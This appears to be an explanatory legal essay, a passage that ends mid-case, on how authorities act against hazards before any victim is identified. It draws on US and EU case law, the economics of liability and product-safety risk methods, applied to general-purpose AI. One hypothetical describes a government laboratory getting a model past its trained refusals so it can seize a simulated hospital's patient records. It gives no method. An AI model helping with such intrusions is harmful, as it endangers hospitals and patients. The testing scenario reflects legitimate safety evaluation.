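# Enforcing against anticipated harms from general-purpose AI without an identified victim

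## Why a missing victim matters in law

Anticipatory enforcement is official action against a hazard before it has caused harm, or before anyone can name a victim. Governments do this routinely. Food inspectors close dirty kitchens before a customer falls ill, and banking supervisors order weak banks to raise capital before depositors lose money. The practice now extends to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and fit into many products, so their makers do not limit them to a single use. Governments worry that the most capable models could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Authorities in the European Union and the United States now have powers to restrict a model on such grounds, and they may have to decide whether to use them before anyone has been harmed.

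Private law gives them little help. A private lawsuit needs a plaintiff, and a plaintiff normally needs an injury.

### Hazard, risk and harm

A hazard is a property of a product, firm or model that could cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood that the hazard leads to harm with how bad the harm would be. Steven Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) gives the example of a restaurant without sprinklers that has a 4% long-term chance of a fire causing $100,000 of harm. Sprinklers would cost $2,000 and cut the chance to 1%. The unprotected dining room is the hazard. The risk is an expected $4,000 of harm, which sprinklers would reduce to $1,000. The harm is the fire itself and whatever it does to the building and the people in it. An inspector who finds no sprinklers can identify the hazard and estimate the risk without any harm having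 occurred.

Shavell multiplies chance by damage for convenience, but this is a simplification. It treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the average amount, and many people would prefer the certain loss if the huge one would be a catastrophe.

A victim can be missing in several ways. Some victims exist but are unknown. Suppose a fire filled a dining room with smoke last night, and the customers went home before anyone took their names. They have already breathed the smoke, and a search might find them.

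The law has more difficulty with statistical victims. Among a thousand restaurants without sprinklers, one would expect about forty fires, against ten if they all had sprinklers. Nobody can say in advance which restaurants will burn. Even after a fire, an injured diner can show only that sprinklers would probably have prevented it, since they would have prevented thirty of the forty. If sprinklers prevented only ten of the forty, the diner could not show even that. A court that required proof that sprinklers would more likely than not have prevented the fire would then reject the claims of all forty groups of diners, although the lack of sprinklers had certainly hurt some of them.

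A future victim has not yet been harmed and may not even have been born, as with a customer who will first book a table in twenty years. There is therefore no event to complain about and no victim to bring a complaint.

### Why private lawsuits usually fail

In the United States the obstacle is constitutional. Article III of the Constitution confines federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court reads this as requiring plaintiffs to have *standing*. A plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The injury must also be traceable to the conduct in dispute, and a court must be able to remedy it.

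The US Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is the leading decision on injuries that have not happened yet. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law on the surveillance of foreigners abroad on the day it was enacted. They often spoke with people the government was likely to watch, and argued that it would eventually pick up their own conversations. An appeals court found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of this and let the case go ahead. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The injury the plaintiffs feared required five things to happen in turn. The government would have to target their contacts, choose this law over its other surveillance powers, win the approval of a special court, succeed in the interception, and catch the plaintiffs on the line. The majority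 also declined to guess how independent decision-makers would use their judgment.

The plaintiffs also argued that they had already suffered a loss, because fear of surveillance had led them to spend money, for instance on travel to meet people face to face. The majority rejected this too, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending a little money out of fear. In a footnote, it conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but it found that the plaintiffs had not shown that either.

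Someone who sued an AI developer for fear of a future attack would have to show a similar chain of events. The model must have the dangerous ability, a stranger must want to misuse it, the safeguards must fail, the stranger must carry out the plan, and the plaintiff must be among the people harmed. At least two of those links depend on the choices of someone who is not a party to the lawsuit.

Claims for money face a further bar. In the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), consumers sued a credit bureau that had placed misleading alerts in their files, linking them to a government sanctions list. The alerts of 6,332 class members had never reached another business, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021). Those members could not claim damages for the risk that their alerts might have been shared. Damages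 compensate for past harm, and by the time of trial it can be clear whether the risk came true. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a risk of future harm may still support a request for an injunction, an order that governs future conduct. But the plaintiff then has to meet the *Clapper* test of how imminent the harm is.

EU data protection law makes it easier to bring a claim, but its limits on compensation are somewhat similar. From 2017 the Austrian postal company Österreichische Post used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from social and demographic data. One man learned that it had linked him strongly to a particular party. The company had not shared this with anyone, but he felt offended and exposed, and he sued for €1,000. In *UI v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held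 that compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an infringement, actual damage, and a causal link between them, so an infringement alone is not enough. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that the damage must reach a certain level of seriousness, so minor damage can qualify if the claimant proves it.

The man also asked for an order that the company stop processing the data, and he won on this at every level of the Austrian courts, including those that refused him compensation. Under EU data protection law, then, a claimant without an injury cannot get compensation but can sometimes get a prohibition. However, he could ask for the order because the data were about him, and a person who fears what a stranger may do with an AI model has no comparable basis for asking.

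### Why a public authority can go further

Standing rules decide who may bring a grievance to court. A legislature gives a regulator its powers, and can let it act on the breach of a rule, or on a danger, without requiring injury. The Court of Justice made this distinction in the Austrian case when it said that GDPR fines serve mainly to punish and "are not conditional on the existence of individual damage". The majority in *TransUnion* likewise treated policing general compliance as a job for the executive branch, not for private plaintiffs who have not been harmed.

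A recent American case supports the same point about money. On June 4, 2026, in *Sripetch v. SEC*, a unanimous Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, can make a wrongdoer surrender unlawful profits without proving that investors lost anything. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) explains that the appeals courts had disagreed, with the Second Circuit requiring proof of loss and the First and Ninth not requiring it. The amount surrendered must still correspond to net profits that flowed from violating investors' legally protected interests, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026), a legal blog. The SEC therefore still has to show that someone has already committed a wrong, and the ruling does not address whether an agency may act on a forecast.

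An authority exempt from the injury requirement must still satisfy its own statute, and some statutes require it to show that injury is likely. It will also have to defend its decisions, because a company ordered to withdraw a product has a concrete injury of its own and can challenge the evidence for the order in court. The people the order protects could seldom have brought a case themselves.

### When to regulate in advance

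Whether the state should act before harm occurs or leave injured people to sue afterwards is as much an economic question as a legal one. The standard treatment is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984). The choice depends on whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

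The companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this into a formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society wants the firm to minimise

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

A firm that faces only the threat of lawsuits will instead minimise

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

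where *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* is everything the firm owns. If suits are certain and the firm is rich enough, the two formulas agree and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the firm takes too little.

In the restaurant example, an owner who must pay for any fire, and can, expects to lose $4,000 without sprinklers and $3,000 with them ($2,000 for the system and $1,000 for the remaining risk), and so installs them. An owner with only $40,000 to lose expects to lose $1,600 without sprinklers and $2,400 with them, and so does not install them. A wealthy owner whose victims sue only half the time doesn't either, because the expected loss is $2,000 without sprinklers and $2,500 with them. Shavell notes that these situations are common. Even a large firm may be able to cause more harm than its assets could cover, and victims of health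 and environmental damage may never sue, because they cannot trace the harm to its source or because it is spread thinly over many people.

In the model, the regulator does not know how dangerous each firm is and has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safe firms and too lax for the dangerous ones. Regulation also costs more to enforce. If checking a sprinkler system costs $500, a regulator spends $500 on every restaurant it inspects. A court examines only the restaurants that burn, and if one in a hundred with sprinklers does, the average cost is $5 per restaurant. Shavell calls this a fundamental advantage of liability, but concludes that society should generally use both liability and regulation, largely because some firms cannot pay for the harm they cause and some causes are hard to prove.

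The conditions that favour regulation look strong for the worst harms that people fear from AI. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which argues for holding AI developers liable even when they have taken reasonable care, concedes that some harms would be so large that no court could enforce a judgment. It is less clear whether regulators or developers know more about the risks. A developer has usually studied its model for months before a regulator sees it, which favours liability. But a government may know things that the developer does not, such as which groups are trying to obtain a weapon, and in an extension of the 1983 model, regulation can then correct for firms that underestimate the danger. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could examine each one instead of writing a single rule for an average firm.

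### What general-purpose models add

A fire inspector can check a dining room against its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no such fixed purpose, so an authority has to decide which of its countless possible uses to worry about. These models also have many users. A fault that shows up once in ten million conversations would show up about a hundred times in a billion, and its victims would be scattered across countries with no reason to connect their troubles to one another or to the model. Shavell expected liability to serve such statistical victims badly.

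Many of the gravest AI scenarios require someone who decides to do harm and uses the model to help, whereas a sprinkler can fail without anyone intending it. A private plaintiff has to predict that this person will act and whom they will hurt. An authority can ask the easier question of whether some of the model's many millions of users are likely to try. It still has to show that the model would help them do more than they already could with a search engine or a textbook. The EU AI Act's concept of "systemic risk" covers large-scale effects specific to the most capable models.

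### Five questions for every regime

Product safety, data protection, consumer protection, financial supervision and the new AI laws all allow some action before harm occurs, but on different terms. Five questions show how those terms differ.

1. What allows the authority to act? This fact or finding is the *trigger*. It may be a danger, a breach of a rule, or a likely injury, and a regime that needs only a breach can avoid forecasting altogether.

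2. How convincing must the evidence be? This is the *standard of proof*. An ordinary US civil case asks whether a fact is more likely than not. With forecasts it matters a great deal which fact that is. Proving that a restaurant more likely than not runs a 4% risk of fire is quite possible; proving that it will more likely than not burn down is hopeless, and a law that demands the latter would rule out action against almost any rare disaster.

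3. Which side loses if the evidence is insufficient? That side bears the *burden of proof*. In *Clapper* only the government knew whom it was watching, and someone suggested at the hearing that it could tell the judges in private. The majority refused, since it was for the plaintiffs to prove their standing. The GDPR shifts part of the burden the other way: a company whose unlawful processing has caused damage escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. AI developers hold most of the test results on their own models, so a good deal hangs on this question.

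4. What can the authority order? The range runs from a demand for documents, through fines and changes to a product, to its withdrawal from the market. Some authorities can also impose an *interim measure*, a temporary order that applies until they have decided the full case.

5. How closely will a court re-examine the decision? This is the *standard of review*. Judges may weigh the evidence afresh, or ask only whether a reasonable official could have reached the same conclusion, and where the science is uncertain they may also have to apply rules on precaution. Under the looser kind of review, an order that rests on a disputed forecast can stand even if the judges would have forecast something else.

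## How courts judge a forecast of harm

When an authority restricts a product because it expects harm, the manufacturer usually goes to court, and judges must decide whether the forecast was good enough. They cannot check the forecast against what happened, because the restriction was meant to prevent the harm. European and American judges developed different ways of judging such forecasts, mostly in disputes over animal feed, petrol and factory air.

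### Pfizer and the precautionary principle

For decades European farmers mixed small doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists worried that this bred resistant bacteria and that the resistance would pass to people, causing medicines to fail. One additive, Pfizer's virginiamycin, belonged to the same chemical family as a drug that hospitals wanted for infections that resisted other treatment. On December 17, 1998, the Council of the European Union withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Nobody had identified a patient harmed by virginiamycin in feed, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk to public health.

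In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, relied on the *precautionary principle*, the rule that serious scientific uncertainty need not delay protective action, but attached conditions to it. Pfizer lost on every point, according to a case abstract from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002).

Before acting, an authority must obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts, as thorough as the circumstances allow. The Council could reject its committee's conclusion, but only with reasons of comparable scientific quality. Among other evidence, it could cite a recent Danish experiment in which resistance had passed between bacteria in the guts of rats.

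The assessment must show a risk that is more than hypothetical. The court did not require conclusive proof, only that the data available at the time adequately supported the risk. An authority may not demand zero risk, because nobody can prove any additive perfectly safe and the demand would justify banning them all. Once the assessment shows a sufficiently supported risk, how much of it the public should bear is a political choice that depends on how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether it might appear only years later.

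The measure must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose, no harsher than necessary, and not excessive for the benefit it brings. Pfizer argued that the Council should have waited for more research. The court allowed the Council to put public health ahead of even serious economic loss.

The judges reviewed these scientific and political judgments only for *manifest error*, a plain mistake. They checked that the Council had its facts right and had followed the procedure, and did not ask whether they would have banned the additive themselves. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case, describes this as leaving the institutions "a certain margin of appreciation" while keeping review thorough enough to prevent abuse.

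In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day, the court also upheld a ban on another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, even though the Council had not consulted the committee about it. The court said that an authority could skip this step only in exceptional circumstances, and only if it had other guarantees of scientific objectivity. Under the European approach, then, a company's main protection against a speculative order is the quality of the assessment behind it.

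The European Commission, the EU's executive, had published similar guidelines two years earlier in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Under the guidelines, precautionary measures should be consistent with similar measures already taken and follow an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. According to the Commission's press release, authorities should revisit the measures as new data arrive, and keep them only while the data remain inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society.

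Under the guidelines, as set out in EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. An authority that acts on precaution may require the producer to prove the absence of danger, but it must decide this case by case. In *Blaise* (2019), a pesticide case examined in the article *Fact or Fiction*, the Court of Justice held that the precautionary principle also binds legislators, but it accepted a system in which manufacturers supply the safety studies on their own products.

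### Ethyl and the meaning of "endanger"

American courts start from the wording of the statute that gives an agency its power, since they have no general precautionary principle. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA used this power to order refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

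Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorb lead from food and flaking paint, and once it is in the blood nobody can tell where it came from. Researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give people lead to study its effects.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), manufacturers argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both arguments, five to four. The majority reasoned that danger means threatened harm and that "no actual injury need ever occur." For example, a town can be in danger from a hurricane that then misses it. The majority contrasted the statute's danger standard with another section of the same Act, which required the EPA to find that a pollutant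 had an "adverse effect" on health before acting.

The court also declined to set a minimum probability. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a less likely harm can qualify if it is more severe. This resembles Shavell's approach of multiplying the probability of harm by the damage, though the judges did not ask for numbers.

Ethyl also wanted the EPA to consider petrol in isolation. The majority answered with an example. Someone with 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air alone would be safe, but another 30 from food would bring the total to 60, a definite threat to health. If the EPA judged each source separately, neither would count as dangerous, and no one could regulate either.

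The court allowed the EPA to rely on trends, preliminary data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". It did not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from an expert agency working at the limits of scientific knowledge under a precautionary statute.

Three of the dissenters accepted that the EPA had used a workable legal standard but attacked its evidence. They noted that every other government department asked to comment had criticised the EPA's health case. The EPA suspected that small children swallowed lead from car exhaust in street dust, but the dissenters did not think even this was more likely than not. They called the rule "a blind stab through a curtain of ignorance". Later evidence has been more favourable to the EPA, since lead in Americans' blood fell sharply as leaded petrol disappeared.

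The judges in the majority disagreed about how closely a court should examine the science. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that "technically illiterate judges" were unreliable reviewers of scientific evidence and should concentrate on whether the agency's procedure was sound. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough to tell whether the agency acted rationally: "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." A judge reviewing a disputed test of an AI model would face the same choice.

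### The Benzene case: how large a risk?

Four years later, the Supreme Court required more of a regulator, under a differently worded law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had cut the permitted concentration of benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene, a component of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had not found that it did so at 10 parts per million. The agency presumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

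In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the US Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Four justices held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, that OSHA had to find a *significant risk* before it set a standard, and that it had wrongly left industry to prove that a safe level of exposure existed. A fifth, William Rehnquist, voted with them because he thought Congress had given OSHA too little guidance on how strict to be.

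Three of the four also spelled out the standard of proof. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not presented a significant risk, but not that any worker would more likely than not fall ill. The risk at the restaurant without sprinklers would therefore meet this standard. OSHA also did not need scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions that reputable science supported, even at the risk of protecting workers too much.

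The same three justices gave two examples to show when a risk is significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene.

The contrast is less clear than it looks, because the water figure is for a single drink and the petrol figure is for repeated exposure. If 200 million people each drink five glasses a day, they take a billion drinks, and a one-in-a-billion risk per drink would kill about one person a day. Over 70 years, each drinker's risk of death would be about one in 8,000.

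A forecast risk can seem slight or significant depending on the period it covers. An industry witness in the case estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If the same people did the work for 45 years, that rate would mean at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is within a factor of two of the justices' own example of a significant risk. The justices left the agency to decide, in the first instance, what level of risk was significant.

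### What Loper Bright changed

From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The US Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now use their independent judgment about what a statute means.

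The ruling did not give judges the same freedom over facts. The majority noted that in the 1930s the Court often treated an agency's factual findings as binding if evidence supported them, while deciding questions of law for itself. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency decisions, still requires courts to review agencies' factual findings and policy choices deferentially. Some statutes also expressly leave a question to the agency's discretion.

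A forecast of harm usually mixes law and fact. Whether "endanger" covers a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is a question of law, and an agency can no longer expect a court to accept its answer. Whether the chance is about one in a thousand is a question of fact, and the court should still defer to a reasoned estimate. *Ethyl* would probably survive the loss of deference on questions of law, because its majority deferred to the EPA's reading but also said it thought the reading was correct. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover a new technology is in a weaker position.

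### When a judge gives the order

An authority that cannot issue an order itself must ask a judge for a *preventive injunction*, which forbids the threatened wrong. In the United States, the test for a temporary injunction lasting until trial comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups sought to restrict the Navy's sonar exercises off California to protect whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that the applicant must show that irreparable harm, meaning harm a later judgment could not put right, is likely before the case ends, not merely possible. The applicant must also be likely to win, and the judge weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Court applied this test to a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board.

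The Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975) shows that a judge can do more about an uncertain danger after a full trial. Reserve processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres that closely resembled asbestos, which were also in the town's air and in Duluth's drinking water. Workers who breathed in large amounts of asbestos had developed cancer, often 20 years later, but nobody knew whether much smaller amounts were harmful, or whether swallowing the fibres was harmful at all.

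The trial lasted 139 days and included testimony from more than 100 witnesses. Researchers examined tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, and found virtually no fibres that could have come from the plant. The main expert appointed by the court, Arnold Brown, could not predict that anyone would get cancer. As a physician, though, he thought that a substance known to cause cancer should not be in the water. The trial judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, and the appeals court suspended the order two days later.

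In its final judgment the appeals court conceded that harm was not more likely than not. It still ordered Reserve to end the pollution, because there was a "reasonable medical concern" and the consequences would be serious if the theory proved right. But it refused to close the plant immediately. Reserve employed more than 3,000 people and was by then willing to spend $243 million on a cleaner process. The workers' union argued that long unemployment might damage health more certainly than the lake water would, and the judges saw some merit in this. They gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste onto land, but told it to start reducing its air emissions at once because the evidence on inhaled fibres was stronger.

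In *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*, the Minnesota Supreme Court gives April 15, 1980, as the date by which the dumping had to stop. Huch (2024) reports that later studies did not establish a serious threat from the fibres.

In *Reserve Mining*, the order on the lake rested on a federal water law that covered pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the order on the air rested on Minnesota regulations that the plant was already breaking. The case does not give judges a general power to forbid anything they think might cause harm, so without a statute like the water law, a government lawyer would have a much weaker basis for seeking an order.

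### The risks of intervening

The best-known objection to precaution, made by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that regulation creates its own risks. If a government keeps a new drug off the market for fear of side effects, some patients may die of the disease it would have treated. If it closes nuclear power stations, it may burn more coal. A principle that forbids every step with a serious risk therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating, and so gives no guidance. Sunstein thought that people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others, especially the risk of missing out on a benefit.

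Because regulation can also cause harm, the precautionary principle fails if it obliges the state to act on any suspicion of harm. The courts have not adopted that version. European rules require measures to be proportionate, and the Commission's guidelines expressly include the cost of acting. Before the EPA banned an additive outright, the Clean Air Act required it to find that the likely replacement would not endanger health as much or more. In *Reserve Mining* the judges considered the illness that unemployment might cause.

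The law therefore allows for the risks that Sunstein had in mind, but authorities and courts may still weigh them badly. A court that looks only for manifest error will excuse an authority that gives them too little weight. The manufacturer will tell the court about its own losses, but a patient who never gets the drug is as hard to identify as one whom the side effects would have hurt, and is no more likely to be in court.

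### A model that passes a dangerous test

Suppose a general-purpose AI model has been on sale for four months. A government laboratory tests it on a simulated hospital network, and in six attempts out of ten the model starts with an ordinary staff account and gains control of the patient records. The developer has trained it to refuse such requests, but the laboratory finds a way around the refusals. An authority wants the model withdrawn, although nobody has reported a real attack.

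The test shows a hazard. To work out the risk, the authority also has to estimate how likely that hazard is to lead to harm. Suppose it expects 20 of the model's 20 million users to try such an attack within a year and the safeguards to stop 17 of them. Suppose it also expects one in ten of the remaining attacks to succeed, since a real hospital has staff who may notice. That gives 0.3 successful attacks a year, less any that the same people would have managed without the model. On this estimate, the chance of seeing no successful attack in the first four months is about 90%, so the clean record is very weak evidence either way.

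A European court applying *Pfizer* would first examine the authority's risk assessment. The developer could attack it as conjecture if it relied on a test score and didn't consider users or safeguards. If independent experts had supported each link between the model and the harm, and the authority had answered the developer's own experts, the court would probably accept that the risk was more than hypothetical. Full withdrawal would be harder to defend, because making the developer block this kind of task for unverified users might achieve nearly as much, and hospital security teams may be using the model to find their own weaknesses.

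An American agency's position would depend on its statute. If the statutory standard were danger, as in *Ethyl*, a modest chance of a grave harm could be enough, provided the agency explained its estimates. If the statute required a significant risk, it would matter a great deal whether the risk was measured for one hospital or for all of them. The chance that at least one of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals would suffer a successful attack in a year is about one in four, while a particular hospital's chance would be one in 20,000. The opinions in the Benzene case do not settle which figure counts.

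A judge would probably refuse to take the model off the market for the four months before trial, because *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely and the chance of a successful attack in that time is about 10%. After a full trial, under a statute that covered endangerment, *Reserve Mining* would support an order to repair the safeguards by a fixed date.

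## Product safety: recalls before anyone is hurt

Every Friday the European Commission publishes an overview of dangerous consumer products that national authorities have reported through its Safety Gate alert system. Many companies consult it when they assess their own goods, according to BAuA's *Safety Gate*, a guide from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. Officials normally assess a product before it has caused an accident, so they have to forecast one. Product regulators have a standard method for doing this, which they use outside court for products such as hammers and candles.

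### The European test

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), covers consumer goods that have no safety law of their own. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risk compatible with its use and a high level of protection, and any other product is dangerous. Enforcement therefore depends on the level of risk and does not require an injury. A risk is "serious" if it calls for rapid intervention, even if its effects would appear only later. Authorities must also take account of the precautionary principle, which is subject to the conditions set in *Pfizer*.

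The manufacturer must gather much of the evidence itself. Before it sells a product, it must analyse the risks and record them in a technical file, which it keeps for ten years and hands over on request. If it has reason to believe that a product already on sale is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem, by a recall if necessary, and warn consumers and the authorities. A product that meets a recognised European standard counts as safe for the risks the standard covers, unless an authority has evidence to the contrary.

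Once an authority in one member state finds a product dangerous, authorities in the others presume it is. If a serious risk can be dealt with effectively only at EU level, the Commission may itself ban or restrict the product, and in urgent cases its order takes effect at once. A manufacturer can challenge a national order in that country's courts and a Commission order in the EU courts.

### Calculating the risk

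National authorities rate a product as low, medium, high or serious risk, using a method that the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) makes binding when they report to Safety Gate. An official first writes a harm scenario, a short chain of events that leads from the hazard to an accident and then to an injury. The official then estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the estimates to get the chance that the scenario will happen during the product's lifetime.

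The European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019), an earlier version of the method, work through several examples. One concerns plastic covers that parents put into electrical sockets to protect small children. The holes in this cover are so narrow that the pins of a plug can stick in them, and when someone pulls out the plug, the cover comes out too. The scenario has seven steps:

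| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The cover comes out with the plug | 9/10 |
| Nobody notices | 1/10 |
| A child is playing with a thin metal object | 1/10 |
| Nobody is watching the child | 1/2 |
| The child pushes the object into the socket | 3/10 |
| The object touches a live part | 1/2 |
| The shock is fatal | 1/4 |

Multiplied together, these give 27/160,000, or about one in 5,900. The official then looks up the probability and the severity of the injury in a grid:

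| Chance over the product's lifetime | Minor injury | Moderate | Severe | Life-threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1/10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1/100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1/1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1/10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| More than 1/100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
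| More than 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than that | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The guidelines rate the risk of a fatal shock from the socket cover as serious, because the injury is life-threatening and its probability is between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000. A child surviving with burns is three times as likely, but the guidelines class the burns as minor, so that risk is low. A product takes the highest rating of any scenario, so the socket cover is rated a serious risk.

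For a socket with no cover at all, the estimated chance of a fatal shock is 3/80,000, about one in 27,000. A death is 4.5 times as likely with the faulty cover. The whole increase comes from the estimated chance that nobody is watching, which is 1/2 with the cover and 1/100 without it, presumably because parents pay less attention to a socket they think is safe.

A hammer shows how much severity matters. Its head is made of weak metal, and the guidelines put the chance that it breaks at 1/10, that a fragment hits the user at 1/10, that the fragment hits the user's head at 1/3, and that it hits an eye at 1/20. The combined probability is one in 6,000, almost the same as for the socket cover. But the injury, loss of sight in one eye, counts as severe rather than life-threatening, so the hammer is only a high risk. BAuA adds that a high rating does not oblige an authority to alert the rest of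 the EU, but the authority still has to deal with the hammer as a dangerous product.

### How reliable the estimates are

Some of these numbers are based on evidence. A laboratory tested the hammer's metal, and the chance of hitting an eye comes from the share of the head that the eyes take up. The chance that a parent fails to notice a missing socket cover is closer to a guess. The guidelines allow guesses as long as the official writes each one down, so that a manufacturer can dispute a particular step. A single figure for the whole scenario would be a "guesstimate" and open to severe criticism.

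Officials can test an uncertain estimate by changing it to see whether the risk rating changes. In another example, a decorative candle contains seeds that catch fire, and the flames spread to the furniture and fill a home with poisonous smoke. The guidelines first assume a 5% chance that someone breathes in the smoke, which makes the overall chance 0.675%. Cutting the 5% to 0.1% lowers the overall chance to 0.0135%, but the risk is still rated serious. The socket cover's rating is less robust. If one shock in seven were fatal, instead of one in four, the overall chance would drop just below 1/10,000 and the rating would fall from serious to high. When a rating changes that easily, the guidelines suggest that the official may want to keep the higher one for safety.

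An official could also get a low rating on purpose by adding steps to the scenario, since each one lowers the product of the probabilities. The 2024 regulation now limits a scenario to five steps and calls for the shortest path to harm, so an official would have to merge some of the seven steps in the socket example.

The calculation leaves out the number of items sold. If the estimate for the socket cover were right, a million of them would kill about 170 children. The guidelines consider sales only later, when the authority chooses a remedy, and a product with a modest risk rating may need quick action if millions of people own it. They also warn officials not to assume that a product is low-risk because no accidents have been reported, since it may be new or minor accidents may have gone unreported.

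For some products the authority can skip the calculation. The 2024 regulation presumes a serious risk if a toy for children under three has small parts that come loose, or if clothing for young children has drawstrings at the neck. It also presumes one for any product that its maker has voluntarily recalled. The authority then only has to show that the product has the feature, since well-documented evidence already links such features to serious risk.

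### American consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 gives the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) two main ways to act against a product already on sale. The more common one applies to a *substantial product hazard*, which is a breach of a safety rule, or a defect, that creates a "substantial risk of injury to the public". When assessing a defect, the CPSC considers its pattern, the number of defective products sold and the severity of the risk. Under the agency's rules, even one defective product can be enough if the injury would be serious or is likely.

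A company must report to the CPSC as soon as it has information that reasonably suggests such a defect. If the agency's staff prove the hazard at a formal hearing, the agency can order the company to stop selling the product and to repair it, replace it or refund the price. A court can review the order based on the record of that hearing. Companies usually agree to a recall long before a hearing.

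The other route is for an *imminent hazard*, which means an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The CPSC has to ask a federal judge, who can have the product seized or order a recall, including a temporary one while the case continues. This route is meant to be faster, but the danger has to be more immediate. Neither route requires that anyone has been hurt.

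### Wheels and carburettors

Cars and trucks fall under a separate law, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces. A manufacturer must notify owners of any defect related to motor vehicle safety, and since 1974 it has had to repair the defect for free. The law defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. The agency has to know how many parts must fail before it can call them defective.

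The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the wheels case, is the standard precedent. General Motors (GM) had fitted about 810,000 wheels of one type to some 200,000 pickup trucks built between 1960 and 1965, and some of them broke suddenly on the road. The investigation began after the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an accident that injured someone, but the government based its case on broken wheels rather than injuries. It submitted sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that the government would have found 1,503 had it contacted every owner it knew of, or about one wheel in 540.

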